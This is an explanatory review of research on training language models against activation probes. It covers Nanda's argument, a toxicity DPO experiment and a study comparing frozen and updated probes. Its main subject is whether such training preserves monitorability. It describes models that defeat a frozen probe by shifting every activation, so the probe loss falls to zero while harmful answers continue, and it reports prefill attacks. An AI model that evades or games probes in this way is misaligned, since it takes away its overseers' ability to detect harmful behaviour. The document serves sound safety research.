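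In *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, Nanda (2026) argued that nobody yet knows how serious this problem is. Developers already train models against imperfect measures of good behaviour, and some aims, such as acting well for the right reasons, may be easier to specify from a model's activations than from its text. He worried less about a probe that stays frozen throughout training, because researchers could probably train a new one afterwards, than about one that is retrained regularly, say every 100 steps. Regular retraining might produce a model that no probe can read, though he also expected it to make the method work better.

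One reader objected that researchers can audit a model trained on its behaviour by looking at its activations, but have nothing left to check once they train on the activations too. Nanda replied that activations can be checked in many ways, and that a different kind of tool might still work after linear probes had failed.

Some earlier evidence comes from a small experiment by Wehner and Fritz (2025), *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*. They had a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments, then used DPO to train it to prefer the reply that a probe scored as least toxic. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%, and a new probe trained afterwards still had an AUC of 0.926. When a text classifier chose the replies instead, the share fell to 11%, but a new probe had an AUC of only 0.770. They suggest that training the model to prefer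 one reply over another by probe score favors keeping the features that the probe uses.

Wehner and Fritz also tried adding the probe's score to the loss as a penalty while fine-tuning the model on toxic comments. This barely reduced toxic replies, from 38% without the penalty to 35% with it. The probe used in training became slightly less accurate, but newly trained probes recovered the lost accuracy. Wehner and Fritz ran each experiment only once and describe the results as noisy.

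### Frozen and updated probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), published in September, tests frozen and updated probes on harmful requests. The researchers used Mistral 7B, which had no training to refuse, and a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusal direction had been removed. At each of up to 50 steps, the model wrote replies to eight harmful and eight harmless prompts. A probe gave each token a score $z(h_t)$, where a positive score means harmful, and the loss was

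$$L = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \max\big(0,\; 1 + z(h_t)\big) + \beta\, L_{\text{KL}},$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tokens in the replies. The first part is zero when every token scores −1 or lower. The second protects ability, much as in HARC. Nothing in the loss mentions refusal.

With a frozen probe, the first part of the loss fell to zero, but the models continued to give harmful answers. The researchers found that training had moved the activations for harmful and harmless text in the same direction, which lowered the scores of both. For example, if harmful tokens score 2 and harmless ones −2, a shift that lowers every score by 3 changes them to −1 and −5. The first part of the loss is then zero, although the two groups are as far apart as before and the replies needn't have changed.

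To prevent this, the researchers continued training the probe after every step, using the same labelled texts but the current model's activations. Shifting all the activations together then doesn't change how the probe classifies them, because its boundary moves with them. The researchers also tried a group of 16 non-linear probes, all of which had to classify a token as harmless. The table shows how harmful the replies were, on a scale from 0 to 1, for plain requests and for an attack that supplies the start of a compliant answer.

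| Model | Training | Plain request | Opening supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | none | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| | frozen linear probe | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| | updated linear probe | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| | 16 updated probes | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3 8B, refusal removed | none | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| | frozen linear probe | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| | updated linear probe | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| | 16 updated probes | 0.05 | 0.07 |
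| Llama 3 8B, original | ordinary safety training | 0.09 | 0.59 |

Ordinary safety training protected Llama well against plain requests but poorly once the reply had begun. Training with updated probes protected it in both cases, probably because the loss covers every token of the reply rather than mainly the opening. The researchers chose the versions of each model that kept at least 95% of its original ability.

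New linear probes still worked after training. Their AUC was 0.85 to 0.90 after training with updated probes, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the untrained models. Replacing the probe with a new one at every step, which is closer to what Nanda feared, gave 0.84 to 0.90, although some later layers became harder to read. Nanda correctly predicted that updating would make the method more effective. The damage he expected to probes did not appear in these runs, but he expected repeated updating to break them *eventually*, and 50 steps of 16 replies each is very little training.

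The test is also limited because it mainly used labelled texts from BeaverTails. It shows that the trained models still process harmful and harmless text differently, but not that a probe would catch the harmful replies they still write. Some of the remaining signal may come from vocabulary. In one example, a trained model answered a request about making a bomb with a recipe for a "bomb" dessert, and a new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The researchers take this as a sign that the harmful concept is still detectable, but the probe could equally be reacting to an alarming word, which is a familiar fault in probes.

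### Harmless replies without refusals

Training against updated probes made the models much less harmful, but it didn't teach them to refuse. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of their replies to harmful prompts. Sometimes they reinterpreted the request as a harmless one, as with the dessert, or appeared to comply but left out anything usable. Many other replies were broken text, particularly from Mistral. For example, when asked for a strategy for posting fake customer reviews, one model wrote an introductory line and then counted upwards from 1.

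This happens because the loss penalises harmful activations without specifying a better reply. It also means a study that counted only refusals would find almost no improvement. The models fully or partially refused at most 6% of the harmless XSTest prompts, but this is weak evidence of good judgement because they hardly refuse anything.

Removing the refusal direction changed these models' harmfulness scores only slightly, by between −0.03 and +0.07, as one would expect if their safety doesn't rely on refusal. The original Llama's score rose from 0.09 to 0.76. The researchers didn't test attacks designed to fool the probes, and they note that such attacks have beaten other activation-based defences in earlier work.

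Further fine-tuning was much more damaging. After training on 400 harmless conversations, the harmfulness score of the Llama model trained with 16 updated probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while the original Llama's stayed at about 0.12. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the new training overrides a small change to a model that had no refusal behaviour of its own. When at least 20% of the conversations were harmful, the original Llama's score also rose, to between 0.82 and 0.86.
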